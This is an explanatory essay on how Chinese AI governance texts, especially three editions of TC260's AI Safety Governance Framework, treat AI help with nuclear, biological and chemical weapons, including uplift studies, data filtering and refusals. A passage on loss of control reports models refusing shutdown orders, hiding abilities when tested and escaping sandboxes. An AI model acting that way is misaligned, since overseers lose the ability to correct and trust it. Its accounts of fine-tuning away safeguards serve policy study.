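# How Chinese official texts treat AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

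## The weapons, the treaties and the kinds of Chinese official text

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese official texts often include the missiles that could carry them, while AI safety researchers usually refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. Now that AI models can answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, governments have to consider whether a model could help someone build such a weapon. China's response is spread across guidance for AI developers, laws on dangerous materials, a code of conduct for scientists, and papers for diplomatic meetings.

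The documents differ in how precisely they describe the danger and the duty that follows from it. They also differ in whether they treat the misuse of AI as terrorism or as proliferation (the spread of weapons to new holders, including states).

### What a model adds

Uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure uplift on harmless tasks in the same way. For *Project Fetch* (2025), the AI company Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked both to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use the company's model, Claude, and the other had only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the teams' results. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, one more than the other team, and took about half the time on the tasks that both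 finished.

Much of the gap between the teams came from the problem of connecting a laptop to the dog. There were many ways to do it, and some of the online information about them was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method, while the other team sorted through the options quickly. The study was very small, with eight people on a single day, and its results were soon out of date. In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer Claude model the same work with no human team. In under ten minutes, it finished four tasks that had taken the faster team three hours, but it still could not fetch the ball.

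*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the gain over what an adversary could achieve with other public tools, such as a web search or an online forum. By this definition, a chatbot that recites an encyclopaedia entry on nerve agents gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Governments worry about a model trained largely on public text because making a weapon takes more than facts. Someone has to know which facts belong together, which published claims are mistaken, and what to do when a step fails, and until recently only a fairly small number of trained people had that knowledge. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems can lower this barrier of expertise by combining and interpreting complex information that is already online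 and tailoring the advice to a particular purpose. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help.

Researchers disagree about how large the uplift is. Treaties and security laws prevent them from testing whether AI helps people make actual weapons, so they usually test people on harmless stand-in tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit when 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, though the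 AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This weakens the interpretation of the trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill protects us. The trial is probably best taken as a measurement of mid-2025 models, and nobody has yet published one of the same size with current models.

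### Four international instruments

China has joined the three main treaties on these weapons, and a Security Council resolution on them binds every member of the United Nations. All four texts are older than modern AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological weapons. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Article III forbids them to assist "anyone" in acquiring such weapons. Article IV requires each state to take any national measures needed to prevent such weapons on its own territory, which extends the treaty's reach to private laboratories and, at least in principle, AI companies. The BWC has no verification body, but a state that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

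Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has an organisation that checks compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and accept OPCW checks, which cover private chemical firms as well as government plants, according to OPCW guidance on national implementation. Each member must also pass laws that ban individuals and companies from doing what the treaty bans states from doing, and name a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

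The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, including China, may not transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" or help a state without them to make one. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on their civilian nuclear material. Every member must also negotiate towards disarmament. The ban on giving help, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, concerns help to *states*, and the treaty hardly deals with private groups that seek a bomb.

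Governments wrote Resolution 1540 to deal with that group. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a disarmament campaign's account, describes its purpose as filling the gap that the treaties had left around non-state actors. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges all states to do three things:

- give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
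- adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use them, or to help or finance anyone who does;
- control the related materials at home, through accounting, physical protection, border checks, export controls, checks on the end user, and penalties for breaches of the export rules.

"Related materials" includes technology only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list already covers it. An AI model therefore falls under this part of the resolution only if someone has put it, or something that describes it, on a list.

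### Terrorism and proliferation

Resolution 1540 covers both proliferation and terrorism, so it can't be separated from the treaties as a purely counter-terrorism measure. Its preamble first describes proliferation as a threat to international peace, then expresses grave concern about terrorism. The operative part forbids non-state actors to have these weapons "in particular for terrorist purposes", so terrorism is the leading example, not a condition. The definition of a non-state actor doesn't mention motive. It covers any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", including a broker who sells controlled equipment purely for money.

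The drafting history of Resolution 1540 also mixes non-proliferation with counter-terrorism. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, recounts how the resolution began mainly as a counter-proliferation initiative and became a narrower code that the Council's five permanent members, including China, could agree on. States saw it as a tool to keep terrorists from acquiring weapons, though its text does not rely on a definition of "terrorist". Because the resolution is a non-proliferation measure aimed at non-state actors, a Chinese official who cites it could be concerned about either proliferation or terrorism.

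The two framings share so much vocabulary that the remedies a text proposes are a better guide to what its drafter has in mind. Under the *terrorism framing*, misuse is the act of extremists, and the remedies are policing, content control and denial of access, such as filtering training data, refusing questions and reporting users. Under the *proliferation framing*, misuse is the spread of weapons capability to any unauthorised holder, including states, and the remedies are treaties, export controls and end-use checks.

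These remedies address different threats. A filter that refuses an extremist's question does little to stop a foreign weapons programme, which can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and alter) and remove the filter. Requiring export licences does nothing to stop an extremist from using a chatbot made in his own country. A government that treats the problem only as terrorism will probably adopt filters but not export licences.

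The evidence on uplift does not settle which framing fits the danger better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes lone actors as gaining mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while remaining limited by their manual skills and equipment. Organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into a working capability. States gain proportionally less because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once their specialists and advanced laboratories use it. The review also highlights insiders, who already work in a laboratory and can get round its checks. Chatbot filters and export licences do little to address this risk, though the accounting and physical protection that Resolution 1540 requires might help.

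### How much force a Chinese text has

Chinese official documents can look alike in translation but differ greatly in legal weight. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023), the Legislation Law, governs how state bodies make statutes, administrative regulations, local regulations and ministry rules. Standards get their legal force from a separate law on standardisation, under which companies must follow mandatory standards but the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. White papers and diplomatic papers create no legal duty for anyone inside China.

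| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | National People's Congress, the legislature, or its Standing Committee | Binding on everyone; the only level that can create crimes |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the cabinet | Binding, below statute |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies, such as the commerce ministry and the internet regulator | Binding in the issuer's field, below regulations |
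| Mandatory standard (强制性标准) | Technical committees draft; the state approves | Companies must comply |
| Recommended standard (推荐性标准) | Technical committees draft; the state approves | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| Technical document (技术文件) | Technical committees and expert bodies | Guidance |
| White paper (白皮书) | State Council's information office | Statement of policy |
| Diplomatic paper | Foreign ministry | Political commitment to other governments |

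The two most relevant bodies for AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services, and TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. The commerce ministry licenses exports of dual-use items, which could serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. The foreign ministry represents China at treaty meetings.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework says more about WMD than any other Chinese AI document, but it is a technical document and sits low in the table. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call its second edition non-binding but explain why companies read it closely. The CAC guided the project. Four months after releasing the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help draft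 a formal standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does.

Even before that happens, the guidance may affect how regulators supervise companies. When the third edition came out in September 2026, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that although the framework is not mandatory, "它是一个标尺" ("it is a yardstick") that regulators can use to assess the companies they supervise. This is one academic's reading, given on state television, and it includes no example of a regulator doing so.

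### Six questions for any provision

Legal force is one thing and precision another. A statute can forbid something so broadly that no developer knows what to change, and a voluntary guide can name the exact test to run. Six questions bring out how specific a provision is:

1. Which weapon does it cover?
2. Whose hands does it aim to keep the weapon out of?
3. Which step towards a weapon does it address: learning, design, getting materials, production or delivery?
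4. What must someone do, or stop doing?
5. Who has that duty?
6. What penalty follows a breach?

One countermeasure in the Framework's second edition is to "ensure exclusion of sensitive [training] data in high-risk fields", in the English that Sheehan and Singer quote. The Framework gives nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as examples of such fields.

The clause is fairly specific about the weapons. It names four families, though it omits radiological devices and doesn't distinguish between, say, a pathogen that could start a pandemic and a crude poison. It doesn't say who should be kept from getting the weapons, so a reader has to look for that elsewhere in the document. It covers the earliest step, learning, which comes long before anybody needs a laboratory. The duty looks concrete, since an engineer can leave data out of a training set, but it depends on the word "sensitive",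 and the clause gives no list or test for deciding whether, for example, a virology textbook is sensitive. The clause also sets no penalty and doesn't say who has the duty. Developers are the obvious candidates because they choose the training data, but a company that further trains someone else's open-weight model also chooses data.

A tighter version could list the data categories, place a specific duty on whoever trains or retrains a model, require a record that an inspector could check, and set a fine.

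## How three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework describe the danger

TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. Each edition sets out principles, then classifies risks, then lists countermeasures matched to those risks. The first two editions each include a passage on WMD among the risks, but the 2024 passage is about amateurs who would no longer need training, while the 2025 passage is about extremists who could draw weapons knowledge out of a model. The 2026 edition deals at length with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and cyberattacks, and it is unconfirmed whether it still has a passage on WMD.

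Internet-security specialists led the drafting. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which translates the CAC's notice on Framework 2.0, names the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, as the organiser. The notice on Framework 3.0, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. None of these bodies specialises in biology, chemistry or arms control, which may be one reason the passages on weapons are short and general. Weapons experts may still have taken part, since both notices also mention research institutes and companies without naming them.

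TC260 issues each edition in Chinese and English, and its English is not always consistent. The table of contents of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates 衍生 ("derivative"), the Chinese term for one class of risks, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. A change in English wording between editions is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the drafters changed their minds.

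### Framework 1.0: the non-expert

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes, those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The second class is divided into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Weapons of mass destruction come under real-world risks, in an item headed "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies". "Dual-use items" is a term from export control.

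The item just before it covers the use of AI in "illegal or criminal activities related to terrorism, violence, gambling, and drugs", for example to teach criminal techniques. So TC260's 2024 classification already included terrorism, but in a separate item from WMD, and the WMD item does not mention terrorists.

The framework warns that AI could greatly lower the level of ability "non-experts" need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles or nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 gives no baseline for measuring this uplift, so a reader can't tell whether "greatly" means compared with a person who has a search engine, a university library or nothing.

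The term "non-expert" refers only to a lack of knowledge, so it covers a curious student who has no wish to hurt anyone as well as a terrorist without scientific training. It seems to exclude a chemist who wants to poison people and a state weapons laboratory. The term is also imprecise because expertise is narrow. A trained chemist is a non-expert in virology, yet people with training in a neighbouring field may well be able to do more with a model's advice than complete beginners can. The list of weapons follows the words "such as", so TC260 was giving an example and may not have meant to exclude anyone.

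The four verbs cover most of the steps toward a weapon, but they don't fit every weapon equally well. "Synthesize" suits a chemical agent or a pathogen but makes little sense for a missile. The evidence that AI helps is strong for computer-based problems, which are closer to design, but weak, at least for mid-2025 models, for laboratory work, which is closer to synthesis. TC260 put all four verbs in one phrase, treating AI as lowering the barrier to each step.

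TC260 gives only "improper use or abuse" as the cause, which covers both carelessness and malice. It does not explain in this item how a model acquires weapons knowledge. Yet the countermeasures in the same edition already include keeping sensitive weapons-related data out of training, which makes sense only if training data are part of the cause. TC260 lists risks to national security, economic security and public health security as the consequences, but does not mention international peace, the main concern of the treaties and of Resolution 1540.

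The same item also covers cyber weapons, but it describes AI's role differently. AI makes it easier for non-experts to design WMD, whereas it designs cyber weapons itself by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The drafters may not have intended this contrast, but it fits the two technologies fairly well, since a model can write and run an attack program by itself, while a physical weapon still needs somebody to handle materials.

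Later summaries of the first edition, Framework 1.0, can mislead. Geopolitechs, comparing it with the second edition a year later, described it as warning that infrastructure failures could help malicious actors reach knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The WMD item in Framework 1.0 mentions neither malicious actors nor knowledge, and infrastructure failures are listed separately. Geopolitechs also described the first edition as having a third class of "derivative" risks, which it doesn't have. Both errors seem to come from reading ideas in the second edition back into the first. The newsletter AI Safety in China stayed close to the text, listing the risk as misuse in dual-use domains.

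### Framework 2.0: extremists and escaped knowledge

SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that Framework 2.0 kept the overall structure of the first edition and added detail in every part. The passage on WMD has a new explanation of the cause, a new actor and a new consequence.

The official English text, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, now describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Control here means governments' and institutions' control over who learns certain things. The model behaves as expected, but when it answers a question, the user learns something that the authorities wanted to keep from him.

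*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, gives an English version that is longer than the official one and worded differently. According to this version, developers train models on very large and varied collections of text, which include knowledge relevant to weapons, and retrieval lets a model add to what it learned in training. Extremists or terrorists can then obtain the knowledge through the model, which makes existing control regimes less effective.

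In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from both, so it can explain material that was never in its training data. Careful selection of training data therefore closes only one of the two routes TC260 describes. The other, retrieval, depends on which documents the system can search, and whoever runs an open-weight model on their own computer chooses those documents.

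Even so, the training route is probably more important for a complete beginner. Retrieval helps when either the person or the model can recognise a useful document. A model with no knowledge of the field would summarise a bad source as readily as a good one. The team without Claude in the robot-dog experiment failed because it could not tell good sources from bad. TC260 was right to name both routes, because they work best together.

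Framework 2.0 adds "extremist groups and terrorists", who "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through a model. It identifies people by their motives, whereas Framework 1.0 identified them by their lack of skill. The change makes the danger easier to picture but leaves out people whom the earlier wording could include, such as a reckless amateur with no ideology or a criminal who wants to sell what he makes. Neither version mentions state programmes. The word "groups" is a useful addition because organised groups have an advantage over lone actors.

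It is less clear which control regimes TC260 had in mind. Most existing regimes mainly control physical items. Inspectors account for nuclear material, customs officers stop controlled equipment, and laboratories lock up dangerous pathogens. Someone who learned from a chatbot how a nuclear weapon works would still have no fissile material, and the safeguards on that material would be as strong as before. The warning is more convincing for biological and chemical weapons, where many of the materials have ordinary uses and the scarcity of expertise has been a bigger barrier. TC260 treated all four types of weapon alike, so it overstated the danger for some or understated it for others.

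Sheehan and Singer regard the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that a modern model inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge during training. They are right about the detail, since Framework 1.0 contains no explanation of this kind. "Inevitably" is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document, because one of TC260's countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data from training. If developers can't keep such knowledge out entirely, that measure can only reduce the problem. In 2025 the second edition added the reason for this countermeasure, which Framework 1.0 had already included in nearly the same words.

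The 2024 list already included AI-assisted WMD and uncontrollable AI behaviour, though in less detail, so it is easy to exaggerate how new the second edition was. Sheehan and Singer list misuse for CBRN weapons among the risks that show how far the framework had developed. The CBRN label is slightly inaccurate, since the passage they quote includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material. They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote in an expert explainer that Framework 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy and gave these two risks as examples.

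Framework 2.0 also gave more space to open-weight models. TC260 warned that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer find the proposed response unsatisfying because it amounts to a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Open-weight models matter for the WMD passage because most ways to keep knowledge from extremists assume that a company still runs the model and can refuse a request.

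The framework also doesn't show how much weight its drafters give WMD relative to other risks. The passage covers one of nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. They read the attention to WMD as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks. They also judge that the document mainly addresses Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, which makes it more likely that the passage reflects the drafters' own views and less likely that they wrote it for foreign readers.

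### Framework 3.0: agents, cyberattacks and a missing answer

The third edition came out on 14 September 2026 and is far longer than the first. Its English version fills about 80 pages, while the last section of the first edition's English version begins on page 26. In the preface, TC260 attributes the growth to AI's move from "回答问题" ("answering questions") to "执行任务" ("performing tasks"), which brings dangers from the network into the physical world. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the first edition covered inherent and application risks, the second added derivative risks such as effects on employment, and the third added agents and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines.

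These additions now come first in the list of application risks. TC260 begins with agents, which may take on permissions they shouldn't have, misread a user's intention or act on corrupted memories. Embodied AI comes next, then a group of risks about AI's effect on cybersecurity.

Framework 1.0 covered cyber weapons and WMD in the same item, but Framework 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own group, with at least three items and an explanatory box. The first item is "网络攻击能力扩散" ("spread of the capability for cyberattacks"), and 扩散 is also the ordinary Chinese word for weapons proliferation. TC260 writes that AI "大幅降低网络攻击的技术门槛" ("greatly lowers the technical threshold for cyberattacks"), because attackers can give orders in everyday language and might even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. This closely follows what TC260 wrote in 2024 about non-experts and WMD. The other items cover defences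 that fail to keep up and agents that attack on their own initiative.

It is unclear whether TC260 kept, moved, shortened or dropped the WMD passage. The first eight pages of the Chinese text, which cover the principles, the inherent risks and the first three groups of application risks, do not mention WMD. The passage could still be in the remaining application risks, which continue to page 12 according to the table of contents, or in the derivative risks, the countermeasures or the appendix on grading risks that follow.

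Official publicity doesn't show whether the new edition kept the passage on WMD. 新华网's release notice, Wen's comparison of the editions and 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's summary of what the new edition stresses, all omit WMD. But these texts are short and leave out many other risks too, so the omission suggests only that WMD were not used to promote the new edition. It seems more likely that TC260 kept some version of the passage than that it removed it, since the opening principles emphasize extreme risks more than those of Framework 1.0 did.

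One of these principles calls on China to study "灾难性风险的共识性准则" ("consensus norms for catastrophic risks") from AI. Framework 1.0, published in 2024, had no such call. Another principle adds risks to "人类生存发展" ("human survival and development") to those that require timely action. Framework 1.0 listed only risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Studying norms is a modest aim, and TC260 doesn't define "catastrophic" in the principles or say who should do the studying. AI-assisted WMD would be an obvious candidate, especially since Hong had already grouped them with uncontrollable AI in his reading of the second edition, but the wording would fit equally well if the drafters were thinking only of AI that escapes human control.

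Other parts of the opening pages bear on WMD without mentioning them. In an item on data, TC260 says that knowledge and sensitive information from training data lie hidden in a model's parameters, and that weak safeguards, leading questions or attacks may bring them out. The WMD passage of 2025 relies on the same mechanism, but the consequence stated here is that data and personal information leak. In a separate item on improper training data, TC260 lists false and biased content but not weapons knowledge. So if TC260 moved the WMD passage, it did not move it into the section on data.

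The third edition is also more direct about the limits of safeguards. TC260 writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that nobody can repair every copy once a flaw is discovered. It also criticises closed models for having opaque rules and being hard for outsiders to audit. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft the edition, told 央广网 that China still urgently needs routine professional testing of safety guardrails. Such guardrails include refusals to answer questions about WMD.

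### The passages compared

The table shows the WMD passages from the first two editions and the cyberattack item from the third, which is the closest match in that edition's opening pages. The last three rows cover the remaining questions from the test of how specific a provision is.

| | Framework 1.0, WMD | Framework 2.0, WMD | Framework 3.0, cyberattacks (WMD passage unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
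| Weapon | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | The same four | Cyber weapons |
| Actor | Non-experts | Extremist groups and terrorists | Attackers (攻击者) |
| Step | Design, synthesis, acquisition, use | Gaining knowledge and capabilities | Launching attacks; building and spreading autonomous cyber weapons |
| Stated cause | Improper use or abuse of AI | Weapons knowledge in training data, together with retrieval | A lower technical threshold; orders in everyday language |
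| Stated consequence | Risks to national, economic and public health security | Weaker control regimes | Less stable and secure networks |
| Duty | None in the passage | None in the passages quoted | None in the item |
| Who has the duty | No one | No one | No one |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The three rows at the bottom are empty because these passages describe only risks. The corresponding duties for companies are among the countermeasures.

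A standards body or testing laboratory would arrive at different tests depending on which of the two WMD passages it built on. Framework 1.0 implies an experiment measuring how much uplift a model gives novices. Framework 2.0 implies testing the model itself for weapons-related knowledge and checking whether retrieval brings out more. This second test is much cheaper, and a developer can repeat it for every new model, but it is a weaker guide to danger because a model may contain a lot of textbook knowledge and still give no real uplift. Neither passage sets a threshold for unacceptable knowledge or uplift.

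Neither edition distinguishes between the types of weapon. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear physics would reveal little about whether it could help with a pathogen, so a standard based on these passages would have to distinguish between them.

### Two meanings of 失控

The Chinese term 失控 (*shīkòng*, "loss of control") doesn't by itself show who has lost control of what, and the AI Safety Governance Framework uses it for two separate dangers.

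The WMD passage of Framework 2.0 uses the first meaning, in which weapons knowledge spreads beyond the institutions that restrict it. The conflict is between people, the authorities who want to restrict the knowledge and the extremists who want it. The model is a channel through which the extremists could get it. The danger is greatest when the model works well and follows its user's instructions.

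In the second, the danger comes from the model itself, as AI escapes human control. Framework 1.0 listed this among its ethical risks, where AI might "in the future" acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, words the 2024 passage more tentatively than the official English does, saying that such a development "could not be ruled out". According to the same report, Framework 2.0 added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Framework 2.0 also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

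By 2026 TC260 had cases to cite, and a box in Framework 3.0 describes industry reports of models that refused to stop when a user told them to, hid their abilities once they recognised a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. TC260 doesn't name the models, but the last description fits the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, which The Straits Times also mentions.

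The frameworks also use the word in milder senses. Framework 3.0 applies 失控 to a single robot, which could set off accidents across an automated warehouse, and the English text of Framework 1.0 uses "loss of control" in an item on faults in applications such as self-driving cars. Both fit the second meaning because a machine is misbehaving, but they are closer to ordinary engineering failures than to an AI that seeks power.

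The two main dangers, weapons misuse and loss of human control, need different responses. Among Framework 2.0's measures against loss of control, Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These can stop an agent in the middle of a task, but they can't take back weapons information that a terrorist has already read. Removing weapons data from a training set, meanwhile, doesn't make an agent obey an order to shut down. Hong groups both dangers as extreme risks, which is reasonable for comparing how many people could die but less helpful for deciding which safeguards to build.

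The fifth principle of Framework 3.0 distinguishes loss of control from misuse more clearly. Its heading, "可信应用、防范失控" ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"), contains the ambiguous word 失控, but the text beneath it uses 失控 for the behaviour of agents and a separate phrase, "防范滥用恶用" ("guard against abuse and malicious use"), for what people do with AI. The principle ends with the aim that AI should always be under human control, which President Xi Jinping had also called for in July 2026. The phrase "preventing loss of control" in the English table of contents therefore does not mark a provision on WMD.

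The two dangers could also overlap. An agent working for an extremist might carry out several steps towards a weapon without further instructions, or an agent might take such steps while pursuing some other goal. TC260 now describes the second possibility in some detail for cyberattacks, where an agent with a legitimate task crosses a boundary, forms the intention to attack and does so without anyone having asked. Framework 1.0 describes no such case for WMD, and in its account a human still designs the weapon.

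## What AI developers are told to do

TC260 describes its countermeasures against weapons misuse in a few single sentences. In the 2024 edition, it calls for keeping weapons data out of training, limiting what a service will do, better tracing what people use AI systems for, and matching testing to the level of risk. TC260 addresses its technical measures jointly to developers, service providers and users, and doesn't specify in these clauses who should do what. A company that trains a model and a company that builds a product on it could each assume that the other was responsible for a given measure.

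Framework 2.0 repeated the measure on training data. It is unconfirmed whether Framework 3.0 repeats any of the four.

Developers elsewhere rely on similar measures. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI, describes five practices: filtering the pre-training data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. TC260's 2024 measures against weapons misuse roughly match four of them. The exception is post-training, in which a developer trains a model further after pre-training, for instance to refuse dangerous requests. Framework 3.0 does, however, attribute unreliable safety mechanisms partly to insufficient alignment during training.

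### Removing weapons data from training

TC260 asks developers to "ensure exclusion" of dangerous material from training data. Training sets can contain trillions of words, too many for people to read, so developers have to use automated filters. A typical filter searches for suspicious terms and passes the documents that contain them to a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely each one is to be dangerous. The developer deletes every document that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off removes more dangerous papers but also more harmless textbooks, and no cut-off can guarantee that all the dangerous material is excluded.

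Two groups published tests of the idea in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful CBRN material, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The models kept their useful abilities, while accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction relative to random guessing, which would score 25%, so the filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's small lead over chance.

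The second group got a stronger result. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) announced the work, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models. In the paper, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues describe training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter that removed material on biological threats from the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and scored close to chance on questions about biological threats.

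The team then tried to undo the effect by fine-tuning, or further training the finished models on chosen texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training. This is probably because safeguards added later teach a model to withhold information, a habit that a little retraining can remove. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject itself, which takes a lot of suitable text and the skill to train on it. That is a serious obstacle for a lone extremist but a much smaller one for a state laboratory with its own specialist library.

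These models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and filtering may work better on larger ones. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. That figure may not apply to weapons knowledge, which is narrower than medicine and overlaps with a great deal of legitimate science.

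Exclusion has also failed under fine-tuning in at least one case. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that works on genetic sequences instead of words, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) recovered part of the missing ability by training the model further on viral sequences. Evo 2 had still learned a great deal of general biology, which probably made the gap easier to fill. Whether exclusion survives fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on how much related knowledge the model still has and how much text the attacker has.

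Filtering is less effective against retrieval, the route TC260 described in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use relevant passages when given them. This result may overstate what a beginner with a search tool would get, because finding the right passage is harder than using one that someone else has chosen. An organised group with one trained biologist could choose the passages itself, though.

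To keep a model from retrieving weapons knowledge, a company would have to filter search results as well as training data, and it can filter search results only on a service it runs. The measures that Sheehan and Singer quote from Framework 2.0 do not include filtering search results. In Framework 3.0, TC260 discusses knowledge bases, document stores and web pages, but as things an attacker might tamper with to make a model's answers wrong, whereas the danger with weapons knowledge is that the retrieved document is accurate.

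Biology is probably the hardest of the four fields to filter. Much nuclear weapons work is secret, and what is public tends to use specialised terms that a keyword list can catch. The facts that would help someone misuse a pathogen are scattered across thousands of ordinary papers on vaccines, infection and laboratory methods, few of which look like a weapons manual. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed roughly 8 to 9% of the data, though the dangerous text must have been a far smaller share. The models' general scores didn't fall, but a vaccine researcher might well notice what was missing. TC260 applies the same sentence to missiles and pathogens, and leaves each company to decide how much biology to filter out.

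A filter on web pages would miss text generated by other AI models, which many developers use as training data. If those models were trained on the weapons literature, their output could contain some of that knowledge. Framework 3.0's item on such synthetic data covers poor quality, accumulated errors and leaks of the original data, but doesn't mention dangerous knowledge.

### Limiting answers and tracing use

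The 2024 edition tells companies to set limits "according to users' actual application scenarios", to cut features that people might abuse, and to provide nothing beyond a preset scope. This is good advice for a narrow product such as a bank's chatbot, which has no reason to discuss toxicology and whose operator can block the subject with little downside. A general assistant has no comparable scope, because its developer sells it to answer questions on almost any subject.

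A general assistant has to answer some questions within a subject such as chemistry and refuse others. Developers train the model to do this, and often add separate classifiers that check the question and the answer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes a training technique called LibraAlign, devised by researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai. It uses a dataset that separates legitimate requests about chemical synthesis from harmful ones. The researchers reported that the resulting model outperformed leading models at staying safe while remaining useful to chemists. Their work addresses a weakness in TC260's clause, which has no test for refusing too much, so a model that refused every chemistry question would satisfy it.

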